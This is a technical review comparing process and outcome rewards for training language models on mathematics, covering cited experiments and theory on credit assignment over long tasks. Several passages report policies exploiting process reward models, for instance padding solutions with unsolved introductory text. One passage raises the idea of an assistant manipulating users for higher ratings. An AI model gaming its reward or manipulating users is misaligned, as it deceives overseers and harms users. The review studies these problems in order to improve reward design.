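The last two rows of the table come closest to a direct comparison of the two rewards. Both models first imitated the human solutions and then went through *expert iteration*, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a model repeatedly imitates its own best attempts. With the ORM, the model wrote 96 complete solutions and kept the one that scored highest. With the PRM, it wrote 96 candidates for the next step, kept the best one and continued from there. The final-answer errors differ by about three problems and the trace errors by less than one problem in 200. When each model wrote only one solution, always choosing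 the most probable token, the ORM-trained model had a lower final-answer error, 31.2% against 34.4%. But the PRM was at a disadvantage because it learned from only 1,560 labelled solutions, so few that its training started from the ORM's parameters.

The low trace error of the ORM-trained models is surprising, because the ORM's training labels covered only final answers. Uesato and colleagues compared its predictions with human labels on 913 steps. The predictions agreed with the step labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that a model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer for itself. This also affected training. Among the models that never saw the human solutions, replacing the answer checker with an ORM cut trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%. (The 19.8% figure is not a fair comparison for 5.5%, because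 it comes from majority voting.)

An ORM can therefore act partly as a process grader. Training newer judge models only on outcomes has a similar but less reliable effect. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes judges that were trained only to assess whether whole solutions were correct, but also became better at finding the first error on ProcessBench. Both skills improved together in a judge based on a model derived from DeepSeek-R1. In a judge based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, judgement of whole solutions improved quickly, but the error-finding score fell later in training.

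Lower trace error also makes it easier to know when to trust a model. Uesato and colleagues let their models decline the 30% of problems on which the reward model was least confident. Final-answer error on the remaining problems fell to about a fifth for the models that had imitated human solutions (from 14.1% to 2.7% in the best case), but only to a third for the model trained on answers. But training on steps did not help with harder material. On pre-algebra problems from MATH, all the models had error rates between 60% and 70%, with no visible pattern by type of training.

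### A rule for choosing, and a warning about mathematics

Uesato and colleagues concluded from these results that outcome feedback tends to suit tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback suits the rest. Chip layout is a good candidate for outcome feedback because a program can measure power consumption and area, while judging each design decision takes detailed expert knowledge. Answering factual questions is a better candidate for process feedback because users can hardly rely on even a correct answer without seeing its sources. Teaching is another candidate for process feedback, since the goal is often to show the steps.

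They also warned that mathematics may be a special case, because wrong steps there usually lead to wrong answers. In other fields, a bad step can improve the result. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may receive higher satisfaction ratings. If people instead judge each of the assistant's actions separately, a later rise in satisfaction does not increase its reward, so training does not encourage it to seek one. GSM8K offers no opportunity for this kind of behaviour, so the experiments do not test the argument.

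### How many step labels the grader has

A year later, Lightman and colleagues reported a clear advantage for step labels on MATH. Their ORM picked correct solutions only slightly more often than majority voting did. Their PRM did much better than both, and its lead grew with the number of candidate solutions. The PRM also led on 234 questions from recent American school exams and mathematics competitions. It picked a correct solution for 72.9% of them, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting.

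The two graders were trained on different data, so the difference in their results may not come only from the type of reward. The ORM's training set was about ten times larger, and the PRM's consisted mostly of convincing wrong solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which they trained three graders on the same solutions with different labels. The first used the large PRM's label for each step, the second used only the large PRM's label for the whole solution, and the third used a label from checking the final answer.

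The grader trained on step labels did best at every size of training set. Its step labels came from the same process reward model as the whole-solution verdicts used to train the second grader, so its lead over that grader shows the value of knowing where an error is. The grader trained on whole-solution verdicts did better than the one trained on answer checks. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which an answer check labels as correct.

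"Let's Verify Step by Step" suggests that Uesato and colleagues did not see the same advantage from process supervision because they had fewer labels. In its small-scale experiment, a little process supervision and a lot of outcome supervision produced graders of similar quality, and process supervision did better as the number of labels grew. The earlier study had 9,856 step labels and the later one about 800,000. The explanation fits the data, but the two studies also used different models and problems of different difficulty, and the later results cover only the ranking of solutions.

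### The reversal between GSM8K and MATH

*Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (Pan, Lialin and colleagues, 2023) found that the better reward depended on the benchmark. The researchers fine-tuned OPT-1.3B, a small language model, on worked mathematics solutions and then trained it with PPO against one of two reward models. One reward model scored the whole solution, and the other scored each step. The researchers combined the step scores by taking their average, product, maximum or minimum.

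The maximum gave the best result on GSM8K, where it raised accuracy by 33% relative to the starting model. On MATH, the PRM variants lowered accuracy, while the ORM raised it by about 18% in relative terms. The ORM did not improve accuracy on GSM8K. Pan and colleagues suggest that judging the whole solution works better on complex problems, and that their PRM may have been too small to assess difficult mathematics.

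The experiment supports this only weakly, for several reasons:

- The accuracies were very low. The main figures appear only in a chart, but extra runs on a single benchmark's problems ended between 0.5% and 2.6%. The MATH test had about 500 questions. If a model starts at 4%, a relative gain of 18% on such a test amounts to three or four more correct answers.
- The "outcome" label was not about the final answer. It recorded whether a solution contained an incorrect step. Both reward models learned from the human step labels in PRM800K, so both were process-supervised in the sense used here.
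- All rewards arrived at the last token. The PRM variants combined their step scores into one number first, so the policy received no direct information about which step was wrong.
- Pan and colleagues trained PPO's baseline network on the ORM's task for every run, which may have favoured the ORM.

It is also odd that the maximum did best on GSM8K, since no mistake can lower it. The gain is therefore unlikely to have come from detecting bad steps.

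The study therefore compares several ways to turn step labels into a single score for a very weak model. It does not compare rewards for answers with rewards for steps, or late rewards with early ones. The reversal may be real, but a cleaner experiment needs to confirm it on models that can solve a reasonable share of the problems.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, provide a partial check. They trained three much stronger models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, using either an answer checker or a PRM that had learned from PRM800K. On a 500-problem MATH test, the process reward did slightly better with all three:

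| Policy | MATH, outcome reward | MATH, process reward | AIME 2024, outcome reward | AIME 2024, process reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.6% | 76.2% | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.4% | 81.8% | 23.3% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 74.2% | 75.2% | 10.0% | 13.3% |

The drop on MATH did not reappear. The newer PRM had 7 billion parameters, compared with 300 million for the one that Pan and colleagues used, which fits the idea that the older PRM was too weak. On the harder AIME problems, the outcome reward did better with two of the three models, so the result may reverse as difficulty increases. But AIME has only 30 problems, and those differences amount to one or two problems.

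### Adding step scores or taking the lowest

The way an algorithm combines step scores can matter more than the choice between process and outcome rewards. GRPO normally adds each step's score to the scores of all later steps. When DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024, it compared the outcome and process versions on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The process version did better on both GSM8K and MATH, though DeepSeek published the results only as curves.

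Both versions took their scores from trained reward models, and DeepSeek built the training data for these models from final-answer checks. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the value of detailed scores than about human step labels or a plain answer checker. It also did not settle the question for DeepSeek, which a year later listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts in the work on DeepSeek-R1.

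Cheng and colleagues found that adding up the scores made training collapse. They replaced the sum with the minimum. If *r*_t is the PRM's score for step *t*, *n* is the number of steps and *w* is the step with the lowest score, the return of step *t* is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

The lowest step score sets the return for that step and every step before it. Later steps receive a return of zero because they cannot change the minimum. In practice, the researchers use a smooth version of this rule that gives the lowest scores the most weight.

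Suppose that a PRM gives the three lines of the late-slip marble trace scores of 0.9, 0.8 and −0.6, with negative numbers for steps it considers wrong:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM score | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Return with the sum | 1.1 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Return with the minimum | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

These are the values before the algorithm subtracts a baseline. The sum gives the first line of this failed attempt a high return, and a policy can raise the total further by writing more lines that score well. In the experiments, the policy learned to write introductory thoughts about a problem without solving it. With the minimum, extra good lines bring no benefit, but the two correct lines become less probable along with the wrong one, much as they would under an outcome reward.

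Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the sum of the process rewards collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the model averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. Training with the minimum instead raised the average to 49.3%, and training with the answer checker alone raised it to 48.3%. The choice between sum and minimum therefore changed the average by about 19 points, far more than the one-point difference between the minimum and the answer checker.

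The results for the other models are also close. On Qwen2.5-7B, the process reward averaged 45.6% and the outcome reward 43.8%. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the averages were 40.3% and 40.6%. One more correct answer on AIME raises an average by about 0.7 points, so none of these gaps is strong evidence. The averages also come from the best saved version of each model. This helps the process reward, because the model eventually learned to exploit the PRM in every run that used it alone.

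The process reward had a clearer advantage in speed. Cheng and colleagues report that training with the PRM needed about 30% as many updates as training with the outcome reward to reach the same accuracy on MATH. That figure excludes the cost of the 800,000 human labels used to train the PRM and of the computing needed to run it.

### Graders with extra information

A process grader often has information that an answer checker lacks. Among the recent experiments, Palandye and colleagues report the largest gap in accuracy between the two rewards. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. It solved 63.73% of the GSM8K test problems after training with the process reward alone and 53.75% after training with the outcome reward alone. Before training, it solved 33.13% without writing out any steps.

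Their process reward compares the result of each step with the intermediate results in the reference solution. It therefore uses several correct numbers for each training problem, whereas the outcome reward uses one. The process reward also gives partial credit to failed attempts. Either difference could explain the gap. A fairer test would also give the outcome-trained model access to the reference solutions, for example by first training it to imitate them. The researchers describe the gap as indicative because they ran each condition only once.

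In other experiments, the extra information comes from a larger model. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, had a 32-billion-parameter model check every step of each solution 16 times without seeing the correct answer. They took the majority verdict on each step and trained 14-billion-parameter judges on the results. Each judge marked the steps of a solution one by one and then gave a final yes-or-no verdict. Only the final verdict was used as the reward, so the policy received one score per attempt, as it would from an answer checker.

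The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained with GRPO on 17,000 problems after it had learned to write its solutions in marked steps. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 34.5% |
| Answer checker with the correct answers | 43.9% |
| Judge that marks each step | 44.1% |
| Judge that also writes a reason for each mark | 47.4% |

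The judge was a better source of reward than the answer checker only when it wrote reasons as well as marking the steps. Yet the judge that wrote reasons was slightly worse at finding errors on ProcessBench, scoring 65.7 against 67.5 for the judge that wrote none, so a judge that finds errors better does not always provide a better reward. As a control, Rahman and colleagues also rewarded attempts by coin flip, which did not improve the model.

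Unlike the answer checker, the judges had no access to correct answers. But they were twice the size of the policy and had been trained using an even larger model. The experiment shows that a strong judge can replace a set of known answers. It did not include an equally strong judge that evaluated only the result, so it cannot show how much of the gain comes from checking steps.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, went further and trained a PRM without step labels or correct answers. They place a "correct" mark after each step up to a suspected error and an "incorrect" mark after the suspected step, and then calculate how probable an existing language model finds these marks. If *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the probabilities of the two marks, the score for a first error at step *j* is

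$$S(j) = \log p_j^{-} + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^{+}$$

The PRM learns to choose the positions that score highest. The language model scores several solutions together, which makes the scores more reliable. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with this PRM as the reward gave 4% higher accuracy than training it with an answer checker.

The policy quickly learned to exploit a second PRM, trained for comparison on the same solutions with the human labels from PRM800K. It also exploited the unsupervised PRM, but less often and less severely. In this experiment the human labels produced the less robust reward, although human labels are usually more accurate.

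### Whether the working is sound

Recent studies also measure the quality of the solution steps, and most of them support the earlier finding that rewarding answers leaves faulty steps in place. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO, changing only the reward. One copy received 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For the other, a grader followed a written rubric for each problem and scored the whole solution from 0 to 10, which was then scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

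The models were tested on the 2024 AIME, with 1,024 attempts per problem. A problem counted as solved if at least one attempt had both a correct answer and sound working, as judged by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model trained on answers solved 26.7% of the problems, and the model trained with the rubric solved 62.6%. If only the answer counts, the figures are about 58% and 84%. Training with the rubric raised both measures, but the gain was larger when the working also had to be sound.

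The types of error also changed. *Miracle steps*, the researchers' term for jumps to a correct result that do not follow from the earlier work, fell from 175 to 50. Solutions that applied a rule without checking its conditions fell from 232 to 113. Errors with no effect on the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer and more detailed solutions.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, produced the scores used to train the grader, and judged the final results. A check against human markers found no bias towards the rubric-trained model. But that model had learned indirectly from Gemini, a much stronger model, and Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of this from the effect of the rubrics.

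The half-billion-parameter model that Palandye and colleagues trained is the exception. They write in their abstract that the process reward led to more valid steps, but their detailed results show the reverse. On 45 test questions, 22% of the traces from the process-trained model were logically valid, compared with 40% for the outcome-trained model and 56% for the untrained one. The process-trained model's traces also differed most in length from the reference solutions, by 6.5 steps on average, compared with 3.6 for the outcome-trained model.

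The sample is small, but the result makes sense because a policy can produce the expected intermediate numbers even when its written reasoning is rambling or contradictory. A process reward improves only the aspects of the reasoning that its grader checks.

Outcome rewards can improve or harm a model's working, depending on the task. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) describes the same 7-billion-parameter model trained on two tasks with a reward for the answer alone. When the model had to schedule activities, both its answers and the schedules behind them improved. When it had to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers, its answers improved, but after a few updates it stopped writing out its reasoning. It also became worse at identifying the right subsequence than it had been before training.

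Part of the difference may lie in how hard the problems are for the policy. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) examines only solutions with correct answers, and uses another language model to score the quality of their reasoning. The reasoning was better on problems that the policy already solved often. During training with an outcome reward, it improved substantially on problems the policy could learn, but stayed poor on many that it could not. A correct answer to a very hard problem is more likely to be lucky, but an outcome reward still reinforces it.

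*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that training on outcomes did not reliably make the tested models' reasoning easier to verify or more important to their answers. Even a trace without errors may have little influence on the answer that follows it. Trace error does not show whether this is the case, because it measures only whether the written steps are correct.

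### What differs between the experiments

The experiments use the words "process" and "outcome" for quite different rewards, which explains much of the disagreement:

| Study | Policy trained | Outcome reward | Process reward | Effect on final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | 70B | ORM | PRM with few human labels | 12.7% error with the ORM, 12.9% with the PRM |
| Lightman and colleagues | none (ranking only) | ORM | PRM with many human labels | PRM ranks better |
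| Pan and colleagues | 1.3B | one score, learned from step labels | step scores combined into one | process better on GSM8K, outcome on MATH |
| DeepSeek (2024) | 1.3B | trained reward model | trained reward model, score at each step | process better |
| Cheng and colleagues | 1.5B and 7B | answer checker | PRM with many human labels, lowest score counts | from 0.3 points worse to 1.8 points better with process |
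| Mang and colleagues | 4B | answer checker | one rubric score per solution | process better |
| Rahman and colleagues | 7B | answer checker | one verdict per solution from a larger judge | process 0.2 or 3.5 points better |
| Gadetsky and colleagues | 1.5B | answer checker | PRM without human labels | process 4% better |
| Palandye and colleagues | 0.5B | answer checker | share of steps that match a reference solution | process 10 points better |

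Process rewards do better than outcome rewards in most rows of the table, but counting rows may overstate their advantage. Several of the studies introduce a new process reward, and researchers are more likely to publish a new method when it outperforms the alternatives. In the rows with the clearest gains, the process grader also had access to a reference solution or to a larger model's knowledge.

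Even the outcome condition provides some information about steps, which narrows the gap that an experiment can find between the two rewards. An ORM picks up some of this information, and Sullivan and Koller showed that GRPO assigns some credit to steps when attempts share a beginning.

The studies support three conclusions about mathematics problems with checkable answers. Rewarding only the final answer is enough for large gains in accuracy, and a good process reward adds a few points at most in the 7-billion-parameter models tested. A grader that examines the logic of a solution can greatly reduce the number of correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. A process reward can give worse results than checking only the answer if its scores are combined badly, as when training collapsed with summed scores.

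The idea that process rewards suit easy problems and outcome rewards suit hard ones rests mainly on the experiment with OPT-1.3B, and these experiments do not establish it. They also do not show what happens in much more capable models, because the largest policy trained in any of them after 2022, a second model from Mang and colleagues, had 8 billion parameters.

The most useful missing experiment would train a policy on the same grader's judgements, given either step by step or as a single verdict, on both easy and hard problems. Lightman and colleagues made this kind of comparison for ranking, and step labels gave better results. For training, DeepSeek's 2024 experiment comes closest, but it used a single small model and has no published numerical results beyond the curves.

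## How task length and the model's starting success rate affect the choice

Outcome rewards tend to be enough when a model already solves a task fairly often. They become impractical when the model almost never completes the task during training. This happens easily on long tasks, because the chances of getting each step right multiply. Accurate step rewards can then make the number of tries needed grow roughly linearly with the task's length instead of exponentially. The evidence for this comes mostly from mathematical analyses of simplified learners, and some of their assumptions fit language models poorly.

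Four results matter most:

- Jia and colleagues prove that outcome rewards need only moderately more data than step rewards if the algorithm learns from recorded attempts that cover the relevant situations well.
- Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, construct a task with only two steps in which outcome rewards need exponentially more attempts than step rewards.
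- *The Critical Horizon* contains a proof that, under certain conditions, the evidence a final result gives about a step fades exponentially with the number of steps in between.
- Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove that outcome rewards work well on problems the starting model has a fair chance of solving, but can need exponentially many attempts on the rest. Accurate step rewards avoid this.

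### An example with eight steps

In an invented task with eight steps, each step offers ten options, only one of which is right, and the result is correct only if all eight steps are right. Blind guessing succeeds on average once in 100 million attempts. If a checker instead judges each step before the next one begins, a guesser needs an average of ten tries per step, or 80 in total.

The gap shrinks quickly as the model improves:

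| Accuracy per step | Chance that all eight steps are right | Attempts per success, checking only the result | Tries per success, checking every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (blind guessing) | 0.000001% | 100,000,000 | 80 |
| 30% | 0.007% | 15,242 | 27 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 256 | 16 |
| 75% | 10% | 10 | 11 |
| 90% | 43% | 2.3 | 8.9 |

A model that is 90% accurate per step succeeds on the whole task 43% of the time. Checking only results takes 2.3 checks per success, while checking every step takes 8.9. With step checks, the model writes about 9 steps per success instead of 19, but training is possible without them. In the 50% row, by contrast, about 94% of GRPO groups of 16 attempts would contain no success and so give no outcome signal.

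Longer tasks have the same effect as lower accuracy. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task once in about 8 attempts, a 50-step task once in about 194, and a 100-step task once in about 38,000. If each step is checked and retried until it is correct, these tasks take an average of about 22, 56 and 111 attempts at individual steps.

### Learning from recorded attempts

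Jia and colleagues study algorithms that learn only from a fixed set of records. Each record lists the situation before each step of an attempt (the state), the step taken (the action), and the attempt's total reward.

The algorithm has to judge a new policy π that behaves differently from the policy behind the records. How well it can do so depends on *coverage*, which is how often the records contain the things that π would do. Two ratios measure it:

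$$C_{\text{state}} = \max_{t,s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}_t(s,a)}{d^{\text{data}}_t(s,a)}, \qquad C_{\text{trace}} = \max_{\tau} \frac{d^{\pi}(\tau)}{d^{\text{data}}(\tau)}$$

Here *d*^π_t(*s*, *a*) is the chance that π is in state *s* at step *t* and takes action *a*, and *d*^π(τ) is the chance that it produces the whole trace τ. The denominators are the same chances for the policy that produced the records, so a high ratio means the records cover π's behavior poorly.

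The two ratios can differ enormously. Suppose a journey has 20 stages with two roads at each, the recorded travellers chose at random, and the new policy always takes the left road. Half of the travellers took the left road at any given stage, so C_state is 2. Only about one in a million took it at all 20 stages, so C_trace is about a million. But if each road always takes the same time, the total times of a few dozen varied journeys give enough equations to work out how long the all-left route takes, even if no recorded traveller took that route and the individual roads were never timed.

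Jia and colleagues turn this idea into a general method. The algorithm uses half of the records to fit a reward for each step, choosing the rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals. It then adds these estimates to the other half and runs any algorithm that expects step rewards. If *J*(π) is the true average reward of policy π and *Ĵ*(π) is the average according to the fitted rewards, then with probability at least 1 − δ

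$$|\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{state}} \, \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of records, |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions, and ≲ means "at most a constant times". For a fixed error, the number of records grows with *H*³. Doubling the length of the task therefore multiplies it by at most about eight, as long as coverage stays the same.

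The hard part of the proof is showing that errors in the fitted rewards cannot cancel out and go unnoticed. If the estimate is half an hour too high for one road and half an hour too low for the next, journeys that used both roads still have the right totals. But other travellers took the first road and then a different second road, and their totals would be wrong, so a good fit across all the journeys rules out such errors.

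The general argument relies on the *Markov property*, which means that what follows a state doesn't depend on how the attempt reached it. The records therefore combine many beginnings with many endings at each frequently visited state. If the error differed from one beginning to another, some of these combinations would have a large total error. So the error before such a state must be nearly the same on every route, and the error after it must nearly cancel it. A new policy that stays among these states only recombines the same pieces, so its total error remains small. It can't visit other states often, because C_state limits how much more often it visits any state than the recorded attempts did.

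This result is of little use for language models when the state is the whole text so far. In the road example, the state would then be the full list of roads already taken. Only about one traveller in a million takes the left road at every stage, so C_state also rises to about a million. Jia and colleagues note that at the level of tokens, state coverage essentially reduces to trace coverage. Even with step rewards, any algorithm needs a number of records proportional to C_state in the worst case. The guarantee becomes useful again if many texts count as the same state, for example because they have established the same facts. The rewards and the policy must then depend only on those facts.

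The total reward in the theorem can also carry much more information than a pass or a fail. If the result of the eight-step task were the number of right steps, a guesser could change one step at a time, watch whether the number rose or fell, and find the answer within 73 attempts. The theorem covers a pass-or-fail reward too, as a step reward that is 0 until the last step, but the fitted rewards then only reproduce the answer check and do not show which earlier step was wrong.

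### A two-step task that defeats outcome rewards

Jia and colleagues left open what happens when an algorithm can choose what to try next. Chen and colleagues give a partly positive answer. With outcome rewards, their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best after roughly

$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}} \, d \, H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

attempts. In this formula, *d* measures the complexity of the functions that the algorithm has to learn. *Coverability*, C_cov, is the coverage that the best possible set of records would provide for all the policies under consideration. This is within a factor of about *H* of what a standard algorithm achieves with step rewards.

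The algorithm must learn the rewards and the values of states together. If it fits the rewards first and explores afterwards, it can get stuck in a region where new attempts add no useful information, and in the worst case no number of attempts is enough. The general version also requires an optimisation that is hard to do in practice. Chen and colleagues give a simpler version for tasks where every action has a fixed result, as when a language model adds a token to a text.

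Their negative result is for a family of two-step tasks with known rules and a reward that depends on *d* hidden numbers. With step rewards, an algorithm can find a policy within ε of the best in about *d*²/ε² attempts. With outcome rewards, any algorithm that reliably comes within 0.1 of the best needs at least about *e*^{cd} attempts, where *c* is a constant. Doubling *d* quadruples the bound for step rewards and squares the bound for outcome rewards.

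An invented example shows how a total reward can hide what the separate rewards show. Suppose a hidden direction in *d*-dimensional space marks the best choice. As the choice gets closer to that direction, the first step's reward rises and the second step's reward falls by the same amount. The first step's reward doubles only when the choice is very close. The separate rewards show whether each choice is closer than the last. The total stays flat until the choice is very close, and in a high-dimensional space a random choice almost never is.

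The task has only two steps, so its length cannot be what makes it hard. There are too many possible choices for any manageable set of attempts to cover, so the positive result does not help. Chen and colleagues designed the task to be hard, so their result proves that the gap can be exponential, but not that ordinary language tasks have such a gap.

### How evidence about early steps fades

In a long task, many steps affect the result, so the result is weaker evidence about any one of them. *The Critical Horizon* analyses how many results an observer needs to tell whether step *t* was sound or faulty, assuming everything after it follows the same rules in both cases.

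The analysis measures the difference between the two cases by the χ²-divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Let Δ² be the difference right after step *t*, and let the *retention* η be the largest share of the difference that can survive one further step. After the remaining *H* − *t* steps, the difference in results is at most η^{H−t}Δ². An observer who accepts a total error probability of ε then needs at least

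$$n \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

results. Solving this for the distance gives the *critical horizon*, the furthest back that *n* results can reach:

$$H_{\text{crit}} = \frac{\ln\left(n\Delta^2/(1-\varepsilon)^2\right)}{\ln(1/\eta)} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

A simple case gives a feel for η. Suppose that an attempt is always either on track or off track, and that its status flips with probability *p* at each step. An off-track attempt can recover, and an on-track one can go wrong. The retention is then (1 − 2*p*)². With Δ² = 0.1, the approximate formula gives these distances:

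| Retention | Matching chance of a flip per step | Reach of 10,000 results | Reach of 1 million results | Reach of 100 million results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.2% | 19 steps | 32 steps | 45 steps |
| 0.9 | 2.6% | 66 steps | 109 steps | 153 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.25% | 687 steps | 1,146 steps | 1,604 steps |

A million results therefore reach back about 110 steps at a retention of 0.9, but only about 32 at 0.7. Collecting a hundred times as many results adds 44 steps at 0.9 and 13 at 0.7.

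If a mistake can never be repaired, however, the retention is the chance of getting a step right. With 99% accuracy over 100 steps, an attempt with a correct first step succeeds about 37% of the time, and an attempt with a faulty one never does. A few dozen results are enough to tell the two apart, even though the first step is far from the outcome. With 90% accuracy, successes are so rare that an observer would need tens of thousands of results. Fading evidence and a low success rate are therefore the same problem in these tasks. When mistakes can be repaired, a model may succeed often even though its results are weak evidence about its early steps.

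*The Critical Horizon* links this to an earlier observation that networks trained on final results to predict success tend to give nearly the same prediction for every early step of a long solution. Such predictions are the best available if the results contain almost no information about those steps.

Several assumptions limit what the formula implies for language models:

- The analysis describes an attempt by an abstract state, such as which facts it has established. Evidence fades only if attempts in different states can end up in the same one. If the state is the whole text, two different texts never merge, the retention is 1, and the formula sets no limit.
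- The observer uses only the results. A model that learns from solutions also reads the text, so it can recognise a mistake it has seen near the end of other solutions. This may be why the ORM that Uesato and colleagues trained only on final answers could also judge steps.
- The critical horizon is an upper limit, and closer steps can still be impossible to judge. In a simulation with a retention of 0.7 and a predicted limit of 26 steps, accuracy fell to chance at about 23.
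- The retention of real language models is unknown. The paper leaves its estimation from data to future work, and its tests of the fading itself used only simulated chains with ten states.

### More rollouts or more checkpoints

Sampling more rollouts from the same point extends the critical horizon only slightly, because the horizon grows with the logarithm of the number of rollouts. Correlation between their results reduces the gain further. In a test on GSM8K problems, the results of rollouts from the same problem had a correlation of about 0.49, and 16 rollouts reduced the variance only as much as 2.2 independent ones would have. At a retention of 0.9, the 16 rollouts add about seven steps to the critical horizon.

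This limit applies to conclusions about many problems. Much of the correlation arises because some problems are easy and others hard, so rollouts on the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. When the model samples continuations independently from one fixed beginning, their results are independent, so extra rollouts keep improving the estimate for that beginning.

A checkpoint is more effective. It is a test partway through that looks at the state of the attempt, for example whether everything so far is valid. Evidence about a step then has to survive only until the next checkpoint. If every step has the same retention, the best arrangement of *m* checkpoints is an even one, because the longest gap determines the hardest step to judge. That gap is

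$$\left\lceil \frac{H}{m+1} \right\rceil$$

steps, rounded up. To keep it within the critical horizon, the designer needs at least ⌈*H*/H_crit⌉ − 1 checkpoints. In a 100-step task with a critical horizon of 32 steps, that means three, after steps 25, 50 and 75. In a simulated 20-step task with three checkpoints, even spacing gave a worst-case error of 0.41, compared with 0.69 for random positions and 0.77 when the checkpoints were bunched near the start or the end.

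If retention varies between stages, checkpoints should go where information is lost fastest. The best method is to place each checkpoint as late as the number of samples allows, then repeat the calculation from that checkpoint. For example, suppose a task has 50 stages, with a retention of 0.6 in the early stages and 0.95 in the later ones. With 1,000 samples, a single checkpoint after stage 16 is enough, because the later stages lose so little information.

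Checkpoints are only useful if they detect the relevant mistakes. *The Critical Horizon* also describes 50 GSM8K solutions by a language model, in which each step's arithmetic was checked automatically. Eight of them had a wrong answer although at least 80% of their steps passed. The paper presents these eight as evidence that a reward should multiply step scores instead of adding them. But in six of the eight, every step passed, so multiplying would also have given a perfect score. The check could not detect mistakes in how the model had set up the problem or reported its answer.

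### What the starting model can already do

Fading evidence matters only if some attempts succeed. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu study how the starting model's chance of success affects how much training it needs. In their setting, a response has *H* tokens with *k* options each, and every problem has exactly one correct response. They use a simplified language model in which training changes only the last layer. They assume that some setting of that layer scores each correct next token at least γ higher than every alternative.

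Their algorithms are versions of *policy gradient*, the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO. Consider the problems on which the policy that writes the attempts has at least a chance α of producing the correct response, and let π_α be their share of all problems. After *T* updates with outcome rewards, the trained model's average error on them is at most about

$$\frac{1}{\pi_\alpha \, \alpha \, \gamma^2 \, T}$$

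ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the starting chance roughly doubles the training required. That is affordable when α is 0.1 but not when it is 10⁻⁸.

For a whole set of problems, they define the *likelihood quantile* Q(ε) as the chance of success that the starting model meets or exceeds on all but a fraction ε of the problems. Suppose a model has a 20% chance on nine problems in ten and can only guess blindly on the rest. If an error of 10% is acceptable, Q(ε) is 20%. For any lower error, training must also solve some of the remaining problems, so Q(ε) drops to 1 in *k*^H.

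The number of times that training must consult the grader depends on this quantile. Ignoring logarithmic factors again, the numbers that suffice are

$$\text{outcome rewards: } \frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\min\left\{\frac{1}{Q(\varepsilon)},\, k^H\right\} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

$$\text{step rewards: } \frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(H \min\left\{\frac{1}{Q_{\text{step}}(\varepsilon)},\, k\right\} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

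Q_step is defined like Q, but uses the model's chance of writing the correct next token at the hardest point of the response. In the worst case, the dominant term falls from *k*^*H* to *Hk*, where *k* is the number of options at each step and *H* is the number of steps. With ten options and eight steps, it falls from 100 million to 80.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also prove that no other algorithm can do substantially better with outcome rewards in the worst case, a limit they call the base model barrier. Better use of the same pretraining data cannot remove this limit either. If there are too few labelled examples, the quantile can stay at the level of blind guessing. Once there are enough to raise it, ordinary training on them already achieves nearly the desired error, so reinforcement learning can add little.

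The step reward must provide information independent of the outcome reward. In the proof, the algorithm checks after each token whether the response so far is correct, and tries again if it is not. Step scores from rollouts would not provide independent information on a problem the model never solves, because they too depend on reaching a correct final answer.

#### Tests of the barrier

In a synthetic experiment, each response had 128 tokens, each token had 32 options, and the problems fell into 32 clusters. After pretraining, the model's chance of a correct response was below 10⁻¹² on four of the clusters. Training with outcome rewards left the success rate on these four at practically zero, while training with step rewards raised their average success rate. The step-reward run used ordinary policy gradient, without retrying individual tokens, so the benefit does not depend on that procedure.

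However, the clusters had little in common apart from a rule linking neighbouring tokens, so learning one gave limited help with the others. A language model may transfer more from problems it can solve to problems it can't. The barrier is a worst-case result, so it does not rule this out.

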